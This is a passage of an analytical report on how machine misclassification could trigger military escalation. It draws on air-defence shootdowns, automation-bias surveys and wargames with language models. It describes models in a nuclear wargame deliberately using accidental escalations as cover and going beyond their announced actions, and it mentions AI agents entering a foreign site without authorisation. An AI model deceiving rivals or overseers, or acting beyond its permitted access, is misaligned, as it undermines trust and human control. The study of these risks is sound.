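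Australia is an American ally, and Albanese could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a rival might react differently. If agents from an American AI laboratory got into a Chinese military logistics site during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might correctly trace them to an American company and wrongly assume that Washington had sent them. American officials would sincerely deny it, but they might not know what had happened either, since OpenAI took about two months to discover the Australian access. Any Chinese retaliation for the accidental intrusion would be inadvertent escalation.

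This kind of confusion has happened before without AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into American military networks that handled logistics and communications. Clarke later said that officials had assumed Iraq was responsible. Investigators eventually found three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The United States had time to investigate because it was choosing when to start the bombing.

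### Evidence that cyber operations seldom escalate

None of the incidents since 1998 started a war. Buchanan and Cunningham, who are among those most worried about the risk, report that studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations find little link between cyberattacks and escalation. In a review focused on the European Union, EuRepoC counted only 11 operations at its two highest intensity levels in 2025, down from 18 in 2024. It cautions that these figures leave out a severe attack on the Polish electricity grid that defenders stopped in time.

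Experiments suggest that restraint is more than luck. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which different kinds of attack on the United States did similar damage. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for cyberattacks than for other attacks. People may therefore treat cyberattacks as a separate and less serious category whatever the harm, which would help keep hacking from escalating to bombing. A discovered intrusion that has not yet harmed anyone ought to provoke them even less. Leaders who want calm can also argue that an ambiguous intrusion may only be spying.

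Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied the nuclear case more directly in a series of international wargames. Teams played a state's leaders in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their nuclear command network was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some learned that they could attack the rival's. Fear of the vulnerability did not lead teams to rush into using nuclear weapons, which counts against the simplest "use it or lose it" argument. It was more worrying that teams with a cyber weapon were confident in it, which encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

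These findings apply only partly to misclassified intrusions in nuclear networks. Survey respondents learned what the attack had done, but the danger in a command network is not knowing what an intruder could do next. The wargame teams learned of their vulnerability from the scenario, so they did not have to interpret a doubtful alarm. Buchanan and Cunningham add that American participants cannot show how Chinese leaders would behave, and that a crisis between great powers is hard to reproduce in surveys and games. People may also be less restrained once a cyberattack kills. *Policy Responses to Destructive Cyberattacks with Wargames* (Harding, 2025) describes three games in which American policymakers faced a large, deadly attack on their own country and showed dangerous confusion about how to respond.

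AI may also create more chances for a mistake. Lohn argues that more attacks, with less human oversight, could raise the overall risk of escalation even if each attack became safer. Suppose that each intrusion a government discovers in a crisis independently has a one in 10,000 chance of leading it to use force. With 100 discoveries, the chance that at least one leads to force is about 1 per cent. If AI halves the risk from each intrusion but raises the number of discoveries to 1,000, the chance rises to nearly 5 per cent.

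The reassuring evidence applies least to automated responses, because the surveys and games measured the restraint of people. Software that only blocks an intruder poses little danger, but software that strikes back at the intruder's network would act on its label before anyone could question it. It also wouldn't treat hacking as less serious than bombing unless its designers had built in that distinction. In Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's games, teams with a vulnerable command network were more inclined to give launch authority to lower commanders or automate part of the process. Acton expected fear of such vulnerability to make governments loosen their controls on nuclear weapons in peacetime. Looser controls could make a government less vulnerable to a cyberattack, but also less able to stop its own forces from responding to a false report of one.

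## Air-defence crews that shot down the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have used partly automated weapons for decades, and they often have only minutes or seconds to judge what a machine shows them. In 1988, 2003 and 2020, crews shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them, and official investigators later reconstructed much of what had been on the crews' screens.

| | Iran Air 655 | RAF Tornado | Ukraine International 752 |
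|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 July 1988 | 23 March 2003 | 8 January 2020 |
| Who fired | US cruiser *Vincennes* | US Army Patriot battery | Iranian Revolutionary Guard battery |
| What the crew thought it was | A fighter about to attack | A missile that homes in on radars | A cruise missile |
| What it was | An airliner climbing after take-off | An allied bomber returning to base | An airliner climbing after take-off |
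| Time to decide | Under four minutes | About one minute | Under one minute |
| Deaths | 290 | 2 | 176 |

### Iran Air 655

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The year before, an Iraqi pilot had hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake, killing 37 sailors, and Washington had then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July, while the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai. It left 27 minutes late from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and its route passed over the battle.

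The ship's Aegis system, which linked its radar, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner accurately throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) analysed the system's tapes, which show a plane climbing steadily at up to about 380 knots and transmitting the civilian code the control tower had assigned. But the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

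The mistake began with the ship's identification equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. One sailor received a code that Iranian F-14s used. His console picked up replies from a fixed distance instead of following the aircraft he had selected. He had left it set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the reply probably came from a military plane on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and the label spread through the control room.

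When the airliner was within about 15 miles, another sailor began calling out that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously makes the evidence fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, instead attributes it to a change of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier, so when the captain asked about the old number, he was given accurate information about the jet. The 1988 inquiry ruled out one kind of track-number confusion, but its timeline lends Cox's explanation some support. About two minutes before the launch, someone on the *Vincennes* called up the old number, which belonged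 to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots.

The captain's main air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the screen in front of him. He passed on the reports instead, and later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain, William Rogers, was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. When an officer said it might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. By then the ship was sending repeated radio warnings, and nobody answered. The lack of an answer was weak evidence of hostility, because most of the warnings went out on a military frequency and the rest did not clearly identify the aircraft they were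 for. Rogers fired when the plane was about ten miles away.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the decisive factor was the rule that an unknown aircraft from Iran was presumed to be an enemy. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought a captain who had relied only on the computer's data might not have fired.

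The crew's experience made the F-14 label easy to believe. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were commercial flights, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week. But the crew also treated the aircraft's supposed identity as evidence of its intent. Even a real F-14 would probably not have been attacking, since the last Iranian air attack on shipping that the inquiry confirmed was in February.

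The equipment's design also contributed. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, and the identification console did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for the origins of such accidents in how armed forces buy and develop software. His cases include the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

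### The Tornado over Kuwait

A British Tornado jet was returning from a mission over Iraq in the first days of the 2003 invasion. As it descended towards its base in Kuwait, the radar of an American Patriot missile battery displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew sent an identification query, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen.

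The crew that shot down RAF Tornado ZG710 believed their system when it wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), programmers had based the criteria for such missiles on the many types in use around the world, which made them very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

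Several other safeguards had failed without the people involved knowing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio link to a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The crew followed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

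The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

It also gave them little reason to think about base rates. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, while coalition aircraft were constantly overhead. If a battery saw 1,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile, software that recognised every missile but mislabelled one friendly aircraft in 200 would raise five false alarms for each real one.

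Eleven days later another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy fighter, killing the pilot. According to SpaceNews, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", as quoted by Breaking Defense.

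### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iranian air defences were on alert for a reply, but the government left civilian airspace open. About four hours after the strikes, a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. A Revolutionary Guard unit with a short-range missile system hit it about three minutes into the flight.

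Iran's own investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar with north, leaving it wrong by more than 100 degrees. A plane climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval. The Guard's aerospace commander said that the operator took the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. By the investigators' timeline, he had somewhat longer, though less than a minute.

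Better recognition software would have helped only if it used something other than the faulty bearing, such as the airliner's speed, climb or transponder signal. A list of the morning's departures would also have helped. Other airliners had already left the same airport safely. It is hard to judge how much of this the operator could see, because the most detailed account of the unit comes from the government responsible for it.

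### How the injured side reacted

Iran believed that the United States had shot down flight 655 deliberately, and Washington's early statements made its claim of an accident harder to believe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Iranian controllers would have known that it was climbing inside the corridor. Crowe also said that the *Vincennes* had been in international waters, but it had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats. John Buche, a State Department official, later recalled in an interview published in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the government was in "full damage-control mode". President Reagan expressed deep regret, and in 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families, but Cox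 reports that Iranians still believe the attack was intentional.

Iran's belief that the shootdown was deliberate did not lead to a wider war, partly because Iran was too weak to fight one. It was losing ground to Iraq, and in April the US Navy had sunk or badly damaged several of its ships in a day. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, mistaking an accident for a threat helped to end a war because Iran was too weak to retaliate.

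Britain had no reason to suspect that the 2003 shootdown was deliberate. The United States was its ally, and the two countries' investigators shared witness statements and wreckage. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) says that the shootdown caused friction in the coalition for months, but offers no evidence for this.

In 2020 Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the Ukrainian airliner, then admitted that its forces had done so by mistake. Many of the victims were Iranian or Canadian, so the countries with a grievance did not include the United States, which Iran had been fighting. A Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation but blamed senior Iranian officials for recklessness. An Ontario judge ruled in an uncontested case that the attack was probably intentional. Canada and other countries pursued Iran through international legal bodies. Meanwhile,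 the United States and Iran were already stepping back from conflict. The Iranian missiles had killed no Americans, and President Trump said later that day that Iran appeared to be standing down.

A misclassification therefore does not cause a wider war by itself. The injured side must also have the means to retaliate and a reason to think that retaliation will help. These three cases did not combine the two, and they are weak evidence about cases that would. Even if each such shootdown had a 63 per cent chance of leading to a wider war, three in a row would end without one about one time in 20. The three are also not a random sample, and none involved two nuclear powers.

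An armed aircraft that is misidentified may respond quickly. In 2003, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Both were on the same side, which could sort out the confusion afterwards. If the aircraft had been Chinese and the battery American, each government would have had some evidence that the other had attacked first.

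The response to one mistake can also make the opposite mistake more likely. The *Stark*'s crew failed to stop an attack by a pilot who had misidentified their ship. Washington then clarified its captains' right to fire early, which made them more likely to fire on a false alarm. The captain of the *Vincennes* cited the *Stark* among his reasons for firing.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

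The Patriot crew's error looks like automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the *Vincennes* as an example of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. This goes beyond the 1988 inquiry, in which Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis had the right altitude and transponder code, but the key crew members did not look at them because they trusted their colleagues too much, which is a different problem from distrusting a computer.

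*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults to measure how people use such advice, with 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

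Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who did well during practice were also less likely to switch. Participants followed the human adviser more often than the algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was still in testing.

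The curve fits the idea that slight familiarity leads to overconfidence, but the experiment measured reliance more directly than bias. It counted changed answers equally whether the advice was right or wrong, and people who heard that an algorithm had been extensively tested had a fair reason to believe it. The participants also needed help, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. The top end of the curve is also uncertain because only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

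Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them.

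This is encouraging, but a crew that accepted false alarms at the cadets' 8 per cent rate would have about an 80 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 20, if each decision were independent. The cadets also did not believe that a wrong answer might kill them. The experiment cannot show that military training made the difference, since West Point selects its students and the public took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots became common.

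Kahn and colleagues report that cadets wrongly rejected the AI's advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and wrongly followed it in 3.9 per cent. For the public, the figures were 45.1 and 9.0 per cent. The rejection rates probably exaggerate the problem. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, and about four in nine of those would have come with AI advice, or roughly 1,560. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. Cadets may well reject good advice too often, but the experiment does not show how often.

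### What a human reviewer needs

A reviewer most obviously needs time, but extra minutes help only if the reviewer can use them to learn something. By waiting, the Patriot crew would probably have learned that their target was an aircraft, but if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. On the *Vincennes*, the check that mattered would have taken a few seconds.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the source they are checking. Three other people on the *Vincennes* supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently. The admiral who approved the plan to engage had no live data link to the ship, so he had to rely on what its crew told him.

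The nearby frigate *Sides* could have provided an independent check. Its captain, David Carlson, watched the same aircraft climb, detected no fighter radar signals and judged that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the *Vincennes* gave its crew a better picture. The more people trust a system, the more they may need an explicit duty to report evidence that contradicts it.

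After the Minab school strike, Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, modified the system to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating. This is not an independent check, because the system is reviewing the same records.

Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments that found people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A more reliable aid can therefore make its human reviewer worse at catching errors, but it may still leave fewer errors overall. Suppose an aid is wrong in ten of every 1,000 cases and its reviewer catches half the errors, leaving five. If a better aid is wrong in one of every 1,000 cases and its complacent reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, about one is left.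 But this advantage may vanish in a crisis, when the aid is likely to be less accurate and its reviewer out of practice.

Exercises can give crews some practice. After the loss of flight 655, Fogarty suggested flying some target drones like airliners, with matching transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. In *Algorithmic Fratricide*, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic recommends exercises in which software gives plausible but flawed advice.

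A reviewer must have the authority to refuse, and enough time and support to use it. Keating cites reports by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that soldiers had only seconds for each decision was probably incorrect, and attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. Either way, a soldier reviewing one name could do little about the policy. Ruzic would let commanders in the field switch off a system that behaves erratically, and would let independent testers block any system that fails their tests.

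Formal authority may matter less than what happens to people who use it. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark*, who had not fired, and he left the service. It did not discipline Rogers, who had fired on an airliner, and later gave him a medal for his time in command. Any captain who knew of both cases would have understood that firing by mistake was safer for his career than failing to fire.

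## Simulated crises with AI advisers and autonomous weapons

The countries with a grievance after the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2020 either could not retaliate or did not want to. Nobody has yet seen a strong rival respond to a machine's mistake, so researchers study how one might respond by using wargames, in which people or programs play governments in an invented conflict. These games can show whether anyone notices an error and, if nobody does, whether the responses to it escalate.

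### A conflict at machine speed

RAND, an American research organisation, designed a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast.

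In this game, players chose how much to delegate and put their systems on different autonomy settings during the conflict, partly to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

Autonomy is hard to use as a signal because a drone that fires on its own looks the same in flight as one with a distant pilot. The rival learns that the drone is autonomous only if the sender announces it, and may not believe the announcement. If the rival does believe it, the threat is serious because no official will have a chance to hesitate. But taking the decision away from officials also removes the people who might have noticed that the AI had misclassified the rival's action.

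Crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones in the game, although switching to uncrewed systems did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives examples in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If an adversary scales back its operations to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to exploit every opening might attack during the lull. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparation to strike. These are arguments rather than events from the game, and Laird grants that people also find such signals hard to read.

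A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is, because different players might have chosen tighter settings. Wong values games for what they reveal, citing the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

### Casualties and retaliation

The conflict in the game escalated until people died, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". Before the game, the designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring.

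*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports a similar view from a workshop on military AI that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Policy experts and scholars considered a massed attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses. They most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by kinetic strikes, then cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to set off a nuclear weapon over its own territory to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse. Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that the use of AI does not by itself make nuclear use more likely.

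The workshop was off the record, so outsiders cannot check how firmly the participants agreed. The participants also knew they were dealing with an attack. If a navigation fault had sent the drones across the border, the target, damage and casualties might have been the same. Kunertova warns that complex AI systems can make foreign interference hard to tell from a malfunction. A government that judges an incident by its damage will probably respond to a harmful accident much as it would to an attack.

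Other games suggest that a state will respond less strongly if nobody dies. In wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, summarised in the Australian defence publication The Forge, the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. A real case from 2019 partly fits this pattern. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States instead launched a cyberattack on Iranian radar and missile batteries.

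A case from February 2018 fits less well. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, then bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded with strikes near Damascus. Russia's intervention eventually ended the exchange. The Forge argues that drones tempt leaders into risks they would not take with a pilot on board. If so, drones could make incidents less dangerous but more common.

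Merely knowing that a rival has advanced AI may not change much. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games as a randomised trial. *Algorithmic Stability*, its paper on the games, reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. This is some evidence against Johnson's worry that states will overreact to what they believe a rival's software can do, though such a trial could easily miss a modest effect.

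### Language models as governments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), which most later work builds on, tested five language models in simulations that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, and another model updated the description of the world. The actions were scored from −2 for de-escalatory steps, such as starting peace talks, to 60 for nuclear escalation.

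All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in a few cases to using nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model toward the answers they prefer. The models are now obsolete, and the study had no human players for comparison.

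*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI decisions in a simulated crisis. The 214 human participants, all with national security backgrounds, formed 48 teams advising the American president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a mass of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed or injured Chinese militia members. The teams then had to plan a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

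The briefing told some teams that the weapon was more accurate and others that it was less accurate, but this had no detectable effect on the rules they set. This is weak evidence that experts do not care how often a weapon is wrong. If half of the 48 teams received each version, a standard test would have had a good chance of detecting only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more between the two groups. China's attitude did affect the teams' responses.

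Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game, each simulating the discussion of a whole team. Their rates of choosing an action were close to the experts' for 16, 10 and 9 of the 21 possible actions, respectively. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon more than the experts did, but only for automated targeting, and all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated advisers hardly argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and the team found no significant change even when the instructions made the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A model that simulates a group of advisers may therefore be a much weaker check than a real meeting.

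Every team knew that the weapon had malfunctioned, so nobody had to notice the error. The game tested how a government handles its own known mistake. Nobody played the Chinese leaders, who would have had to decide whether to believe an American explanation.

Caution may not always be safer. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which a human team and an AI separately played the US National Security Council. The human team tried to raise the stakes and show that it would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. China invaded in the AI's game and backed down in the human team's. One play of each is weak evidence, but the results match what the deterrence model predicts. A scoring system that counts only escalatory moves would have rated the AI's play as better.

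### Fifty words of instruction

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argued that calls to restrict these models were premature because users could control much of the escalation themselves. They reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They lowered its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Separately, they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

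| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Added instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear use, which had occurred about six times in ten runs of the original version. All versions still escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

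These changes had large effects, and an officer without technical training could make them. But the study doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. An instruction to think about de-escalation might lower the score just as much after a real invasion. This is similar to raising a classifier's threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. At a low temperature, a model that misreads a report will also tend to misread it the same way every time, so asking again will not reveal the mistake.

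### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London used newer models and a longer game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced their intentions, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

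The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions of them. The table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and posturing (125 or more) | 100 | 100 | 93 |
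| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike (850 or more) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 7 | 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the rival, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included threats as well as strikes.

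GPT-5.2 seemed to behave differently under deadlines. Nine games had no time limit, and in 12 a player who was behind at a certain turn would lose. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never escalated above 450 and lost all four games against other models. With one, it always reached at least 450 and won six of eight. If deadlines had no effect on winning, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the wins alone are only suggestive. The escalation levels are stronger evidence. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

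### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne's game also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one. The player learned that this was an accident, but the rival saw only the action. Accidents happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. Of these studies, Payne's comes closest to simulating a machine error that a rival has to interpret.

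Some players knowingly amplified their own accidental escalations. In one game, Claude wrote that an accidental escalation "may actually provide cover" for the nuclear posturing it was about to choose deliberately. Gemini, playing against itself, planned to take advantage of an accident that had made it seem more reckless than it was. A human government might do the same, since admitting a mistake can look weak and the rival may not believe the admission.

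The opposite misreading also occurred. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it often went further than it had said it would. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" or a lack of control, but Payne judges that it was a deliberate strategy.

A rival's record determines how believable an accident is. Suppose that one move in 20 is an accident, and that an accident always goes beyond what the player announced. Claude exceeded its announcements in 3 per cent of its low-level moves and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Against a rival that overshoots on purpose 3 per cent of the time, the chance that a given overshoot is an accident is

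0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 64%.

Against one that does so 60 per cent of the time, it is about 8 per cent. A state that bluffs in a crisis is therefore much less able to explain a malfunction when one would be most dangerous.

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into all-out attacks. Both accidents ended their games, so they provide no evidence about how a rival would have responded.

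### Where the escalation comes from

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. It argues that the source of the escalation is still unknown and that researchers should look for it.

The models may escalate because they are imitating the thrillers and accounts of past wargames in their training data, and few stories about nuclear crises describe ones that end quickly. Payne suggests that Cold War writing about tactical nuclear weapons as usable may also have shaped the models' choices, and that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving models the same choices and payoffs in a dispute between two shipping companies. If the escalation mostly disappeared, the nuclear setting would be the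 likely cause.

People in wargames also play roles and know that nobody will die, so the problem predates language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames tend to produce escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral consequences of war. If so, some of the aggression in these studies comes from the wargame format and would appear with any player.

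The scenarios can also encourage escalation. Payne told the model playing the rising power that its opportunity "may not come again", and Claude quoted that line when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Every game had a winner, decided partly by territory. A model that escalates under such instructions may simply be trying to win. This objection applies less to Rivera and colleagues' study, in which models escalated even from a neutral start.

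Small changes in wording also make a large difference. If fewer than 50 words can cut an escalation score by more than half, the score reflects both the model and the prompt. Elbaum and Panter also summarise a study by Jensen and colleagues, in which seven models answered questions about 400 scenarios and were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Developers have released stronger models since all of these studies, and the new models may not behave like their predecessors.

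The most serious limitation of these games for studying misclassification is that the players usually receive true information. Lamparth and colleagues told their teams that the weapon had malfunctioned, and the experts at the Baltic workshop knew that the drones were attacking. The accidents in Payne's game hide the intention behind an act, but the rival still identifies the act correctly. These games mostly begin with the decision, after the sensing, classifying and reporting in which the errors at NORAD and in Special Operations Command arose. In most of the language-model games, the model also makes the decisions, whereas governments are more likely to use one as an adviser to people who can question it.

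### An experiment with false labels

A better experiment would put false reports into a game at a rate the organisers control. Two teams of five could play rival governments, Blue and Red, in separate rooms. On the second turn, Red's missile launchers would leave their garrison. The organisers would randomly assign each game to one of three versions.

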